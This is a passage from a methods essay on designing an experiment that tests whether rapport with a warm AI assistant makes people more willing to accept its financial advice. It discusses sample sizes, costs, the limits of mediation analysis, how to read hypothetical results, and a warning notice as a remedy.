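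Explaining half the variance is optimistic, because it requires a correlation of about 0.71 between the baseline measure and the outcome. Akbulut and colleagues used people's answers to attitude questions to predict their answers to the same questions five days later, and the coefficients ranged from 0.55 to 0.78. Guesses about beans will probably predict budgeting decisions less well. A correlation of 0.5 would explain a quarter of the variance and reduce the required sample size from 3,140 to about 2,350. A pilot can estimate the correlation before the researchers fix the sample size.

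At £12 an hour, the conversations cost £30 per person. Twenty minutes of baseline measures and half an hour of budgeting add £10. Recruiting 3,520 people would cost up to about £140,000 before bonuses, and a study large enough to detect an effect of 0.1 would cost about £560,000.

### Why the sample is so large

Most of these participants are needed to compare the familiar assistant with another one. Researchers would need only about 310 people in two groups to detect the full 8-point rise in acceptance of the familiar assistant's advice. They would need ten times as many to isolate the 5 points specific to that assistant. Gelman's figure of 16 applies when the difference between two effects is half as large as their average.

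Splitting those 310 people into four groups would give the study about a 14% chance of detecting a 5-point transfer effect. Any significant estimate would also have to be at least 11 points, more than twice the true effect. Such low power is common. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* reports that the median power to detect a typical interaction was 18% across 159 recent psychology studies.

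That article also tests ways to increase power without adding people. One is a one-tailed test, which would reduce the sample from 3,140 to about 2,470 but looks for an effect in only one direction. Warmth put some people off in the month-long trial, so researchers need to be able to detect a negative effect too. The article found a larger gain from mixed designs, which here would give each person advice from both assistants. If a person's two scores correlate at 0.5, about 780 people would be enough, although each would have to solve twice as many problems and might guess the study's purpose. That version would suit a follow-up study.

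*Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a historical review, describes an old disagreement about experiments that vary two things at once. The statistician Jerzy Neyman thought they worked well only when the two things did not affect each other. Frank Yates replied that no other kind of experiment could show whether they did. Many clinical researchers have since used these designs to test two treatments in one trial, and set their sample sizes by assuming no interaction. A transfer experiment can't make that assumption because it measures the interaction.

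### Why mediation analysis can't prove that rapport was the cause

If the warm conversations raise acceptance of the familiar assistant's advice, the researchers can say that the conversations caused the rise, because they were assigned at random. But the researchers did not assign rapport. The warm assistant may also have been more flattering, put people in a better mood or held their attention longer, and any of these could explain the rise. As EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Mechanisms* points out, mechanisms are hard to identify because they aren't randomly assigned.

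Mediation analysis is meant to divide an effect into the part that runs through a measured variable, here rapport, and the part that doesn't. In the usual method, the analyst multiplies the warm assistant's effect on rapport by the association between rapport and acceptance of advice. Suppose warmth raises rapport by 10 points, and within each group, acceptance is 4 points higher among people with 10 points more rapport. The analyst would conclude that rapport accounts for 4 points of the effect.

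That conclusion could be entirely wrong. People who are generally trusting may feel closer to any assistant and also follow more advice, which would produce the association within each group even if rapport had no influence on anyone's decisions. The analyst would then credit 4 points of the rise in acceptance to rapport even if flattery had caused all of it.

The difficulty remains even in a very large study. If Ruth talked to the warm assistant, the analyst would need to know what she would have done after the same conversations had she felt only as close to it as she would have felt to the neutral one, which nobody can observe. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, show that when the outcome and the measured variable are both binary, randomising only the treatment leaves a range of possible indirect effects that always includes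 zero.

Analysts usually narrow this range by assuming that people in the same group with the same baseline answers differ in rapport as if by chance. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, note that even a randomised experiment cannot test this assumption directly, and recommend calculating how much the conclusion would change if it were false. Measuring more variables after the conversations doesn't solve this problem. For example, the warm assistant may change perceived competence, which may then affect both rapport and acceptance. The standard method cannot adjust for such a variable even when researchers have measured it.

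A further experiment could vary rapport differently, by randomly encouraging a change in it, as in the designs Imai and colleagues describe for intermediate variables. For instance, if a pilot showed that naming the assistant deepened rapport, researchers could ask a random half of each first-stage group to choose a name. This design requires naming to affect acceptance only through rapport, but naming might also make people feel responsible for the assistant. The result would apply only to people whose rapport changes when they choose a name.

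Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, warn that some threats to mediation analysis persist even in experiments. Several studies that build rapport in different ways would make a more convincing case for rapport as the mediator. If naming an assistant, talking to a warm one and choosing one's own all increased both rapport and acceptance, flattery alone would be a less plausible explanation.

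### Reading four possible results

The table gives invented results for a study that 3,140 people finish. Each figure is the acceptance rate after warm conversations minus the rate after neutral ones, in percentage points.

| Result | Unsound advice, familiar assistant | Unsound advice, other assistant | Sound advice, familiar assistant | Sound advice, other assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific effect | +6 | 0 | +6 | 0 |
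| General effect only | +6 | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Good advice only | 0 | 0 | +6 | 0 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the standard deviation is 25 points, the estimate of transfer has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way.

A specific effect would be the clearest evidence of cross-role trust transfer. Researchers should still check that acceptance rose for the familiar assistant, because a drop for the other one would give the same estimate. The result would not mean that rapport always worsens decisions. These participants follow 6 percentage points more of the sound advice and 6 points more of the unsound, so with equal amounts of each, they make as many right decisions as before. If nine in ten recommendations were sound, their share of right decisions would rise by 4.8 points. They could still lose money overall if the rare bad recommendation were expensive enough, as it might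 be with Ruth's pension.

If acceptance rises equally for both assistants, the warm conversations may have made people more willing to follow AI in general. Or the bond may have spread to the second assistant because people knew it ran on the same model, much as reciprocity spread between related computers in Takeuchi and Katagiri's experiment. A follow-up could use another company's assistant. It could also include a few recommendations from a person, since three weeks of pleasant conversation might make people more agreeable towards any adviser.

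Before concluding that rapport raises acceptance of sound advice only, researchers need to test directly whether its effect on sound advice is larger than its effect on unsound advice. Drawing that conclusion because one effect is significant and the other is not is the same shortcut that Simonsohn warns against. The test's margin of error depends on the correlation between people's two acceptance rates. It is again about 3.5 points if the correlation is 0.5, and about 5 points if there is no correlation.

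A null result is informative only if its interval is narrow. An estimate of zero with a margin of 3.5 points rules out a transfer effect of 5 points. If only 1,400 people had finished, the margin would be about 5.2 points, and the same estimate would leave a 5-point effect possible. For a null result to be informative, rapport must also have differed between the groups, and acceptance must have had room to rise.

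### A cheaper version in one session

In a single-session version, participants talk to a warm or neutral assistant for ten minutes and then solve the same twelve problems. The session lasts forty minutes and costs £8 per person, so 3,140 people would cost about £25,000. This version can show whether a warm manner immediately makes people more willing to follow that assistant's advice in another role. Researchers could also use it to estimate how much acceptance varies from person to person, which they need to know before choosing a sample size for the longer study.

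For the £140,000 that the three-week study costs, researchers could test 17,500 people for one session each and detect an effect of about 2 percentage points. But they would measure the effect of a first impression, which might disappear within a week, and a null result would not rule out transfer after three weeks.

### Announcing the change of role

An extra group could test a simple remedy. These participants would have the warm conversations and get advice from the familiar assistant, but before the advice they would see a notice that the assistant is now acting as a budgeting adviser and that its earlier support is no evidence of its skill with money. With about 780 people finishing in each group, the study could detect a difference of 3.5 points between these participants and those who saw no notice. Recruiting the extra group would cost about £35,000.

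This comparison would show whether the notice reduces acceptance of unsound advice after warm conversations, but not whether it interrupts trust transfer, because any warning might make people more cautious. Adding a sixth group, with neutral conversations, the familiar assistant and the same notice, would distinguish the two effects. Suppose that without the notice, people accept 44% of the unsound advice after warm conversations and 38% after neutral ones. If the notice reduces these figures to 38% and 32%, it has lowered acceptance equally in both groups and left the effect of rapport intact. If it reduces only the first figure, so that both are 38%, it has removed that effect. Researchers should also measure acceptance of sound advice, since a notice that makes people reject good recommendations could harm them as much as the bad ones would have.
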